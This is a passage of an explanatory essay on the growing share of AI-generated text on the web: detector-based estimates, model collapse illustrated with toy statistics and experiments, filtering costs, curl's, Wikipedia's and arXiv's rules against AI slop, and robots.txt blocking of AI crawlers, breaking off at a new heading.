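Visokay and colleagues measured f on pages archived before 2022, when the web contained almost no text written by language models. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. It detected 72% of the texts in a standard collection of AI-written English, but only 36% of AI-written texts in other languages. They added a second detector for pages containing English and combined the results in a statistical model that accounts for both false positives and missed AI text.

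The narrow margin around 24% understates the uncertainty. The second detector did little better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on the first. Nobody has a labelled sample of recent web pages, so the model assumes that the detector catches AI text on the web about as often as it did in the test collections. The model also does not account for similarities between pages from the same site.

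*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), used the same archive and an open Pangram detector but arrived at a much lower figure. It took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. The detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026, compared with about 1% of those from before ChatGPT, according to Pew's methodology. With f at 1% and s at 72%, the formula raises the 10% to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for English-only pages and 20% for pages that mix English with another language, or about 28% for the two groups together. For the studies to agree, Pew's detector would have had to miss two-thirds of the AI pages.

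Part of the gap probably comes from the text each team ran through the detector. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages where it was under 500 characters. Pew used the archive's plain-text copies, which usually include menus and footers. Pew's detector setting also flagged far fewer old human-written pages (1% against 4.5%), so it probably caught fewer AI pages too. These differences may not explain the whole gap, and the share of English pages with AI text could be anywhere from a tenth to a third. Both studies show that share rising steadily.

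Studies of new pages give higher figures than snapshots, which mix new pages with many older ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. Pangram's commercial detector classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by the end of that period. The detector made no errors on texts longer than 50 words in the team's own small tests, but real web pages are more varied.

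Pew also found a 35% share among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The match is partly luck, since Pew's pages span more than three years and only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Still, a 35% share among new pages is consistent with 10% overall if pages published since ChatGPT's release make up about 29% of the archive.

The highest figure comes from the marketing firm Graphite. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite ran 55,400 English articles and listicles through three detectors and found that AI had written most of the text in about half of the new ones. That share has barely moved since early 2025, while the estimate by Visokay and colleagues has risen faster than before. Both trends can be right because Graphite left out the shop pages, service descriptions and personal sites that make up much of the web.

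| Study | Pages | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, all ages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, all ages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Axios, on Graphite | English articles, newly published, early 2026 | About 50% |

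AI text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. Among the few hundred best-connected sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. Among the least-connected 90% of sites, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, 27.5% of pages did. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on American university and government sites.

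### Is the new text worse?

Dolezal and colleagues are among the few who have tried to measure whether AI text makes the web worse. They compared the share of AI text in each month's sample with several measures of quality. Pages with AI text had an average score for similarity in meaning 33% higher than other pages, and their tone was far more positive. The researchers found no significant link between the share of AI text and the rate of factual errors, the variety of writing styles or the number of outside links.

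The result on errors is weak evidence that AI text is accurate. Another AI model extracted up to five claims from each page, and fifty recruits checked them, spending an average of 41 minutes on five pages. That is under two minutes a claim if every page had five. A false statement about an obscure subject could easily pass such a check. The team also had only 33 monthly samples, too few to detect a small effect.

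The loss of variety may harm training more than the errors do. A developer can remove a page that contradicts reliable sources, but it is harder to recognise a problem in thousands of accurate pages that make the same points in the same way.

### A toy case of model collapse

Model collapse can be illustrated with a bell curve in place of a language model. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in some unit. The "model" is a mean and a variance estimated from n measurements. It generates n artificial heights, which become the only data for the next model, and so on.

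A sample's spread around its own mean is on average slightly smaller than the spread of the distribution it came from, because the sample's mean lies in the middle of the sample by construction. The estimated variance is therefore, on average, (1 – 1/n) times the variance of the previous model. After t rounds, the expected variance is:

(1 – 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Very tall and very short people have almost vanished from the data. The mean also drifts because nothing corrects it, and after 100 rounds it is typically off by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

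The usual correction, dividing by n – 1 instead of n when estimating the variance, does not prevent this. In a typical run, about 36% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The average variance over many runs stays at 1 only because it grows greatly in a few of them.

Rare information can disappear sooner than common information. Suppose a fact appears on one page in 1,000, and a model is trained on 1,000 pages drawn at random. The chance that none contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model trained without the fact cannot reproduce it in the text used to train later models.

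### The experiments that raised the alarm

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, the computer scientists who coined the term model collapse, proved that the bell curve's variance shrinks to zero in the long run even with the corrected formula. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), they also tested for model collapse in a language model. They took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model predict the 64 that followed each block. They trained the next generation on these predictions, which formed a new training set of the same size.

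They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting a text. The original model's perplexity on wikitext2 fell from 115 to 34 with the extra training. Later generations, trained only on generated text, still learned something but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If this means a rise of 20 to 28 points, they lost a quarter to a third of the original gain. Their output also drifted off topic, and the fifth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by writing about something translated into more than 100 languages.

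In another version of the experiment, every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. This attracted less attention than the headline result, though it is closer to how developers work, since none of them would discard all their human text.

The experiment was small even for its time. The model was weak to begin with, and its first output, before any collapse, describes an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century. Beam search, the method used to generate text, favours the most likely continuations, so it probably made the text even less varied. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat the work with larger models but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. They warned about the "indiscriminate use" of generated text, a qualification that many later accounts left out.

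### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that the experiments had thrown away the old data at each step, whereas on the real web new text joins the old. When they kept all the data, adding each generation's output to the original, the error no longer grew without limit.

The heights show why. Suppose the first 100 measurements stay in the data and each round adds 100 artificial ones. In the second round the new data make up half of the total, in the third a third, and in the hundredth a hundredth, so each round can do less harm than the last. The expected variance in round k shrinks by a factor of:

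1 – 1/(nk²)

With n = 100, the first round loses 1% of the variance, the second 0.25% and the third about 0.11%. The losses add up to only about 1.6%, even after infinitely many rounds. Keeping the old data leaves 98% of the variance, while replacing it with each new set leaves 37% after 100 rounds. A developer who discards the old data but includes 10 fresh measurements of real people among the 100 in every round would end up with about 95%.

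Most of the conditions for accumulation hold on the web. Common Crawl still has its snapshots from before ChatGPT, and anyone can download them. AI text dilutes only the newer snapshots.

But accumulation alone is a weak guarantee, because a bounded error can still be larger than the error of a model trained only on human text. The old text also doesn't cover events, products or discoveries since 2022, and for these, developers depend on the part of the archive that is mixed with AI-generated text.

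### Small shares, large models and the word "collapse"

Some researchers think that even a small share of AI-generated text in training data is harmful. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that a share as low as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training data grow, and that larger models can be harmed more because they fit the subtle flaws in generated text more closely.

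A simple average shows how such a small share can have this effect. Suppose 99.9% of the measurements are unbiased and 0.1% come from a faulty source that is off by one standard deviation. Random errors cancel out as the data grow, but the faulty source shifts the average by 0.001 of a standard deviation however many measurements there are. With a million measurements, the random error has also fallen to 0.001, so collecting more helps little. The result sounds worse than it is, because the remaining error of one-thousandth is negligible for many purposes.

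This finding and the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not contradict each other, since an error can stay within bounds and still stop falling. The argument is partly about words. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted at least four things that researchers had described under headings like model collapse:

- the error grows without limit
- the output shrinks to one or a few types
- the output becomes uniform, with all differences smoothed out
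- flaws from earlier models grow stronger in later ones

In the toy case, the error and the narrowing occur together, but a language model could show one without the other. A model might keep its average accuracy while its prose became more uniform, which would fit what Dolezal and colleagues found on the web.

Larger experiments have since tested the deliberate use of generated text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on a mixture of natural and synthetic text does not necessarily make a model worse. The right kind and proportion of synthetic text brought substantial benefits, although it contained a narrower range of word sequences than natural text. Textbook-style synthetic text, however, produced some of the patterns of model collapse. Because the experiments covered only one round, they do not establish what would happen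 after many.

Most studies also follow a single model learning from itself, or use a statistical stand-in, as Wang (2025) points out in *LLM Web Dynamics*. On the web, models from many companies learn from one another's output and from text that people have edited. This could preserve variety, because different models have different flaws, or spread the flaws they share. None of the experiments above trained several generations of models on successive real crawls, so they don't show how a web that is 24% AI-written affects a leading model.

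### What has happened to leading models

Leading models kept improving through November 2026, although Common Crawl had by then contained a noticeable share of AI text for about three years.

This refutes the popular forecast that chatbots would soon get worse from training on their own output. It is weaker evidence that the pollution does no harm, because developers have also used more computing power and better training methods, which could hide the effect of worse data. Nobody outside the companies can compare these models with versions trained on cleaner text. Capability tests favour problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and a model could do better on those while becoming less accurate on obscure facts.

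Deliberate synthetic data is part of the explanation. A developer who generates programming exercises can run the code and discard whatever fails, so the errors do not pass to the next model. An AI-written page about a village festival usually enters the crawl unchecked. Dolezal and colleagues add that the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour, mostly use newly generated data or practice environments, so they expect web pollution to have little effect there.

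### Filtering and its errors

Developers can also remove AI text before training. The error rates measured by Visokay and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what a filter based on the open Pangram detector would do to 1,000 pages of each kind:

| Pages | AI pages before filtering | AI pages left | Human pages wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 328 | 92 | 30 |
| English and another language | 202 | 57 | 227 |
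| No English | 170 | 108 | Almost none |

On English-only pages the filter works fairly well, lowering the share of AI text from 33% to about 13% while discarding fewer than one in twenty human-written pages. It discards more than a quarter of the human-written pages that mix English with another language. Visokay and colleagues suspect that site templates, more than the writing itself, trigger many of these false alarms. On pages without English, the filter leaves nearly two-thirds of the AI text in place.

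Pangram's newest commercial model is a better detector. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 as AI-generated, and caught 71% of the non-English AI texts. But the company charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues used it only for spot checks. The free detector processed about 30 texts a second, and at that speed an average Common Crawl snapshot, with 1.6 billion usable pages, would take about 20 months. A large company can divide the job among hundreds of machines and finish in days, but a university laboratory may have to go without screening.

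Licensed data avoids some of this work because the publisher can say where the text came from, but it can still contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, in which a detector found AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local papers. A developer could also prefer well-linked sites, where AI text is rarer, or rely more on old snapshots.

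Each of these methods risks losing rare facts. The rabbit breeder's page may be the only one that describes a certain local breed, and it belongs to the part of the web with the most AI text. A developer who favours well-linked sites would lose the page, but keeping every obscure site would bring in a great deal of AI text.

Small languages are even worse off. Of the non-English pages in the sample, 55.5% were in languages missing from every collection that Visokay and colleagues used to test the detectors, so nobody knows how well a filter works on them. Much of the text in these languages may also be poor. Mitra and colleagues cite research which found that low-quality pages were more likely than good ones to have machine translations into less common languages, probably to earn advertising income. An English-language model can be trained on a huge stock of older human text, but in a language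 with a few thousand web pages, a few automatic translation sites can remove most of the variety.

### Who pays, and whether the publisher is a herder

Filtering takes computing time and removes text from developers' corpora, and detectors can also harm the people whose writing they flag. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. A false positive can damage a writer's career when it is public, though it does the writer little harm when it only removes a page from a training corpus.

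Readers have no filter for AI-generated text. Mitra and colleagues argue that a long, careful article used to be a sign of effort, which helped people decide whether to trust it. Now that a program can write one in seconds for almost nothing, readers have to check more for themselves or trust less. This burden may well be larger than the one on developers, who can clean a page with a fraction of a second of computing.

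The publisher of cheap AI pages is better compared to Hardin's polluting factory than to his herder. The herder needs the pasture next year and, in the ten-herder example, bears a tenth of the loss himself, whereas a publisher who earns advertising income from generated travel guides does not train language models and bears almost none of the damage to the corpus.

AI companies are closer to the herders, because they sell the tools that produce the text and then have to train on a web that contains it. Suppose ten of them use the same crawl, and one could watermark its output with a hidden pattern that identifies AI text. This would cost that company 1 and save each of the ten 0.3 in filtering. The ten would save 3 in total, but the company that added the watermark would end up 0.7 worse off, so none has a reason to go first.

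A law could make them all do it, and several countries already require some form of labelling or watermarking. Dolezal and colleagues doubt this will be enough, because people can easily remove the marks from text. They would prefer a way for human authors to prove they wrote something, which would put the burden of proof on people who are not polluting.

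## Community rules against AI-generated submissions

Watermarks need the cooperation of AI companies, but a community that reviews submissions can make its own rules. Volunteers review new articles on Wikipedia, security reports to the software project curl, and papers sent to arXiv, a free server where scientists post their work before journal review. Time they spend on one submission is unavailable for others, and a submission that takes minutes to write with a chatbot can take hours to check.

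### False reports to curl

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and phones, cars and televisions contain copies of it. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, through a website called HackerOne. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, according to the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*.

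About 20% of the security reports sent to curl in 2025 were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Three or four of the security team's seven members work on each report, each spending half an hour to three hours on it, so a report takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At a 5% rate, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirms. Some members have only about three hours a week for curl.

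Rewards averaged about $1,100, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning was worth about $11 to the sender for a few minutes of prompting. The harm was greater than this gain and fell on other people, as Hardin's argument requires, although Stenberg thought many senders believed they were helping.

In May 2025, Daniel Stenberg of curl began asking everyone who submitted a security report whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent slop (Willison, 2025). Reporters answered honestly three or four times and then stopped admitting AI use, according to the Linux news site LWN. A banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. Stenberg also considered charging a fee, refunded for valid reports, but he thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

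At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for bug reports. The project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time, the blogger mjtsai noted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. It moved its reports to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By then the number of reports had dropped considerably, though Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, could not tell whether this was because of the end of rewards or the change of site.

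### Too many good reports

The lull had ended by April, when reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and reporters had used AI for almost all of them. But the slop had gone. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the slop began. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. This suggests that better AI tools did more to end the slop than anything curl did.

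The team was no better off. According to Willison (2026), in May it was receiving more than one report a day and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever. If each report still took 1.5 to 12 hours, seven a week would take 10.5 to 84 hours. Bad reports had been a form of pollution, and a project can try to ban polluters. The new problem is closer to overgrazing, except that each report may benefit the public. Stenberg refuses to ignore AI-assisted reports because that would leave users exposed to the flaws the reports describe.

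In November the AI company Anthropic, whose free scanning service curl had asked to join, sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the last was dangerously wrong because its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Even so, by November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as its paid programme had found in about six years.

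curl has responded by sharing out the work. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them, and it keeps only serious ones private. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit the flaws, which Stenberg accepts as unavoidable. The team has also raised the bar for calling a bug a vulnerability. It can't simply dismiss all the minor ones, because outsiders can appeal to have a real vulnerability added to the international catalogue of known flaws.

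### Wikipedia's deletion rules

The curl project came to tolerate AI, but English Wikipedia's editors, who had thought a ban on AI too harsh in 2023, adopted one in March 2026.

Wikipedia's editors began by speeding up deletion. Someone can generate an article in a minute, but editors normally discuss an article for about a week before deleting it. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete some AI-generated articles without that discussion, 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. According to 404 Media, the rule covers two kinds of evidence. One is text that a chatbot meant for its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other is plainly false citations, such as a link to a book that does not exist, or a paper on a beetle cited for an unrelated subject. Either is a good reason to think that nobody read the text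 before posting it. A careful user of AI would remove both, so the rule mainly catches careless use.

Since 2023, a group of volunteers called WikiProject AI Cleanup has searched for AI-generated articles on Wikipedia. Wikipedia also has a guide to the signs of AI writing, which include promotional adjectives, curly quotation marks and overuse of "moreover". These signs can justify a closer look, but *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* notes that editors may not speedily delete an article based on style alone. The guide also warns editors against just removing the signs, since that would hide deeper problems such as invented sources.

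Wikipedia's March 2026 ban went further than its earlier guideline on large language models, which covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may no longer use a language model to generate or rewrite article text. They may still use one to copyedit their own writing or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets editors undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one, once they have established that the person has a history of using AI. The edits must match, in timing and pattern, others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. If the person is the only significant author of an article, an editor can propose it for deletion, and an uninvolved administrator checks the case after five days. Anyone can stop the deletion or restore the text, but must first check the sources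 and take responsibility for the content.

This shifts the work of checking from editors to whoever wants an article back. Previously, an editor who suspected fifty articles had to examine the sources of all fifty to find the false statements. However, accurate text will sometimes disappear because nobody has time to restore it.

It is hard to tell how well the rules are working. Princeton researchers found signs of AI in about 5% of 3,000 articles created in August 2024, before any of these rules existed. A similar count today would be a useful test. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded the cleanup group, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" when editors adopted it. Since September 2026, Wikipedia has also warned people who paste text containing hidden chatbot traces, which may stop some careless submissions before a volunteer sees them.

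### arXiv's bans and monthly limit

arXiv's moderators are volunteer experts who check that a paper is a proper piece of scholarship and belongs in its category. They do not referee it as a journal would. In September 2024 arXiv received 20,569 submissions, and in September 2026 it received 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 requests for support, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

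arXiv's first restriction, in October 2025, applied only to computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025), its announcement, explains that review articles, which summarise other people's research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. The computer science section had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to 404 Media, and The Decoder reports that many were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of its existing rules. The change reduces the work of arXiv's moderators but moves much of the checking to journal and conference reviewers, who are also mostly unpaid.

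In January 2026 arXiv also began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, a university email address was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that a large fraction of fraudulent submissions were AI-generated.

In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include references to papers that do not exist and a note telling the author to replace made-up data with real results. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal.

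Dietterich said that banned authors would afterwards have to get each paper through peer review before posting it. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some returning authors have to do this, usually for no more than three papers.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. This resembles a stint, a limit on how many animals each commoner may graze on a shared pasture. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a poor submission uses up part of its sender's allowance even if arXiv never proves misconduct. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

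The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, roughly 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A single month is weak evidence, but there are good reasons to doubt the limit will achieve much. It does not restrict the number of submitters, and it applies only to the person who submits the paper. As the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out, members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Five co-authors can still post ten papers a month.

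### Deezer's royalty pool

On the music streaming service Deezer, the scarce resource is money. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of royalties according to each track's share of plays. If €1 million is shared among 100 million genuine plays, each play earns one cent. A fraudster who uses a program to play AI-generated tracks another 2 million times collects about €19,600, and everyone else loses the same amount. Because the gain equals the loss, this is closer to theft than to overgrazing. In October 2026 Deezer reported, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They made up only 1–3% of plays, but in 2025 as many as 85% of those plays were fraudulent. Deezer labels the tracks, leaves them out of its recommendations and lets listeners filter them. Labels help listeners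 but do not stop programs from playing tracks, so protecting the pool depends on detecting false plays and refusing to pay for them.

### False accusations and good AI-assisted work

Programs that detect AI text make too many mistakes to determine who broke a rule. If people wrote half of arXiv's September submissions without AI, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing, about the rate Pew's researchers achieved on old web pages, would flag around 200 innocent authors a month. arXiv uses a detector only to choose which papers moderators should look at. It bans authors for reasons they can check and dispute, such as an invented reference.

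These rules can still penalize innocent people. arXiv holds all co-authors jointly responsible, so a careful researcher can lose a year's access because a colleague pasted in a false reference. It makes exceptions for people listed as authors without their permission and for collaborations of thousands, which it expects to find and punish the person responsible. Wikipedia's presumptive removal carries a greater risk of error, because editors can remove a person's own writing if it resembles the AI-generated edits around it. However, the penalty is lighter, since anyone can restore the text after checking it.

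curl avoids most of this problem by judging the report instead of its author. Stenberg noticed in 2025 that some worthless reports probably came from people, and that they wasted just as much of his team's time. Most reports now include a short program that triggers the fault, so the team can run it and see whether the fault is real. Deciding how serious the fault is takes longer.

The curl project also provides the strongest case for accepting AI-assisted work. In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that curl had not received any valid reports made with AI's help. By early 2026 he knew of more than a hundred that had led to fixes, and a permanent ban on such reports would have left real flaws in place.

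arXiv also accepts AI-assisted papers, provided that authors disclose significant use and take responsibility for the contents. But its monthly limit treats good and bad papers alike. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post that she openly drafted with the chatbot Claude, objects that the limit sets the pace of science by how many papers volunteers can handle. A researcher whose AI tools run analyses overnight may well have more than two worthwhile results a month. arXiv's answer is that nobody yet knows how many papers one person can properly stand behind, and that it needs time to find out.

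Wikipedia's ban excludes the most good work, but Wikipedia has a reason for it that curl lacks. No program can yet determine whether an article represents its sources fairly, so a reviewer has to read them. When checking takes this much work, it is more reasonable to restrict how people write. The case for the ban would weaken if a tool could check citations quickly and reliably.

### How the rules compare with a manor court

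These communities can refuse a submission and expel its sender, which makes them the closest modern equivalent of a manor court. Some meet the five conditions for penalties better than others.

| Condition | Wikipedia | curl | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known users | Almost anyone can edit | Anyone can open an account | Newcomers need an endorsement |
| Countable use | A public record of every edit | Reports are easy to count, hours are not | Two new papers a month |
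| Identifiable offenders | Chatbot phrases, false citations, past edits | Reports that fail the team's tests | Chatbot phrases, invented references |
| A penalty that reaches them | Deletion, then blocks | Bans that a new account evades | A year's ban, then sometimes peer review |
| Accepted authority | Rules that editors agree among themselves | Stenberg and the security team | Staff, section chairs and volunteer moderators |

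The main difference is the penalty. An active scientist cannot easily work under another name, just as a commoner could not easily move to another village. Suppose that checking a list of references takes an hour, and that arXiv catches one careless author in fifty. To deter carelessness, the ban has to be a greater inconvenience than fifty hours of checking, which it surely is for someone who posts several papers a year. It is less of a threat to someone who bought a single paper from a paper mill, a business that sells authorship, and may never need arXiv again.

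A one-year ban for a first offence is also unlike the small first penalties that Ostrom found in lasting commons, and some scholars think the ban is too harsh. Wikipedia's penalties are closer to the ones she described. A careless newcomer may lose one article, while someone with a long record of AI use can lose every contribution that fits that record.

Enforcing these rules also takes up time they are meant to save. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raises this problem in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). He cites an estimate that thousands of papers with invented references will appear on arXiv every year, and arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer any appeal. At two hours each, 3,000 cases a year would take 6,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. If arXiv pursues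 only a few, authors may decide that the risk is worth taking. Manor juries had a much lighter load, with only a few farming matters at each session.

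## robots.txt and the blocking of AI crawlers

Wikipedia, curl and arXiv can refuse a submission because the sender wants them to publish it or act on it. A crawler, however, needs only a site's pages, which are already public. Since 1994 site owners have tried to limit crawlers with robots.txt, a file of instructions that a crawler can ignore. Many owners now use it to ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, and some have added barriers that work without the crawler's cooperation.

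### How the file works

The file has a fixed address on every site, such as example.org/robots.txt, and a crawler should read it before fetching anything else. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /search
```

Each group of lines begins with the name of a crawler, and the asterisk covers every crawler without its own group. A lone slash means the whole site, so GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should fetch nothing. Most other crawlers should avoid the drafts and the search pages. A crawler with its own group ignores the general one, so OAI-SearchBot is allowed to fetch the search pages, which the owner may not have intended.

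If a site has no robots.txt, crawlers may fetch everything. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that RFC 9309, the technical standard for the file, describes its rules as "not a form of access authorization". The server sends pages to crawlers whether or not they obey the file.

Search engines had good reason to obey robots.txt, because they needed sites to stay open and the sites wanted the visitors they sent. The developer agamsingh9 argues in *The Web Scraping Consent Model Was Always Broken* that people tolerated crawling because copying a page was part of leading readers to it. The law seldom had to step in. Grimmelmann writes in *AI Scraping and the Open Web* that it protected sites against serious abuse and treated ordinary scraping as mostly harmless.

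Ostrom's small penalties depend on people who deal with each other repeatedly and care what the others think. Search engines and websites were in roughly that position. A company that copies a site once for training has less to lose from a dispute with its owner, but companies that run answer engines have more to lose because they need fresh pages.

### What crawling costs small hosts

For many libraries and other small hosts, the immediate problem was server load. Maimann (2026), in *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots*, reported for the Canadian broadcaster CBC in November that scrapers were slowing or crashing academic libraries' sites. Like the Wikidata Query Service, a library catalogue is vulnerable because each search makes a database do new work.

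The University of Delaware Library normally received fewer than 10 simultaneous queries a second at the start of the day, but this suddenly rose to 80 to 100. At the University of North Carolina, Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025) dealt with intermittent disruption to the public catalogue for several days in a row. Thousands of requests arrived every minute, and each looked like an ordinary search. According to UNC Libraries' *Library IT vs. the AI bots*, one of the first clues was an unusual number of searches for Finnish music.

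*AI Scraping Bots Are Breaking Open Libraries, Archives, and Museums* (Maiberg, 2025) reports on a survey of 43 institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania, which found that bots had knocked some collections offline. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of how bad the problem can get than of how common it is. The American Library Association was still receiving reports of automated searches flooding catalogues in September 2026, according to *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* (Stroshane, 2026).

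Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, received a $5,000 bandwidth bill after one AI company's crawler downloaded 73 terabytes. It later saved $1,500 a month by blocking AI crawlers, according to *Web Data Diminishes*.

*99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (PatronView, 2026) gives the most detailed public figures from a single small host. PatronView is a database of American museum donors with 1.5 million pages, which its owner built by scraping public documents a few times a year. In one week in August 2026, the server sent out 1.28 million full pages, while the visitor statistics recorded 5,977 page views, one for every 214 pages sent. The statistics miss people whose browsers do not run the counting script, but those people cannot account for most of the gap.

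At that rate, the scrapers fetched enough pages in a week to copy about 85% of the site. Donor records change slowly, so a fresh copy every week gives a scraper little, and the loss probably exceeds the gain, as Hardin's argument requires. The owner also found that in June, Anthropic's crawler read 35,000 pages for each visitor that its chatbot sent, more than ten times the 3,000 that Cloudflare had reported for the web as a whole.

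PatronView's worst day was 22 April 2026, when it received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 IP addresses, nearly all in China. The owner blocked all traffic from China, then from Vietnam and Singapore. Nobody knows who sent the requests or whether they had anything to do with AI. The same is true of much of the traffic that has overwhelmed libraries.

### Who asks AI crawlers to stay away

OpenAI announced in August 2023 that GPTBot would follow robots.txt, so site owners could block it by name. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) records the first wave of restrictions on AI crawlers at sites that supply widely used training corpora. Between April 2023 and April 2024, these restrictions grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the tokens in those corpora. They covered more than a quarter of the tokens from the best-maintained sites, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal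 for a new kind of licensing file.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites. They found that 25.2% of the top thousand fully banned GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top hundred thousand and 10.6% of the top million. Among 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% did so. The share was 55.4% among outlets that a fact-checking site rated high for accuracy and 3.7% among those it rated low. This fits Peyronnet's prediction that the best publishers close their sites first, although high-quality outlets may also have more staff to maintain the file.

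The newest count is AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), from 25 November. Of the 6,368 leading sites whose robots.txt it could read, 16.8% blocked GPTBot and 17.8% blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Only 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler, so most owners who block GPTBot object to training more than to search. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot because it had counted sites that refused it access to the file as blocking every crawler, and it corrected the figure four days later. The sites it then excluded may include some of the most restrictive, so 16.8% could be too low.

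Startups mostly leave their sites open to AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies in October 2026 and found that 3.2% blocked a training crawler. The researchers sell services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, but the low rate is unsurprising because a startup's website is mostly advertising for its product.

Many bans have gaps. Cui, Zha and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* and found 5,880 conflicts between the rules for AI companies' own crawlers and the rule for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Text from a site that refuses GPTBot but admits CCBot can still end up in OpenAI's training data, because AI developers use Common Crawl's archive. An owner who wants to keep text out of training therefore has to know every organization that collects it, including those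 that pass it on.

### Whether AI crawlers obey

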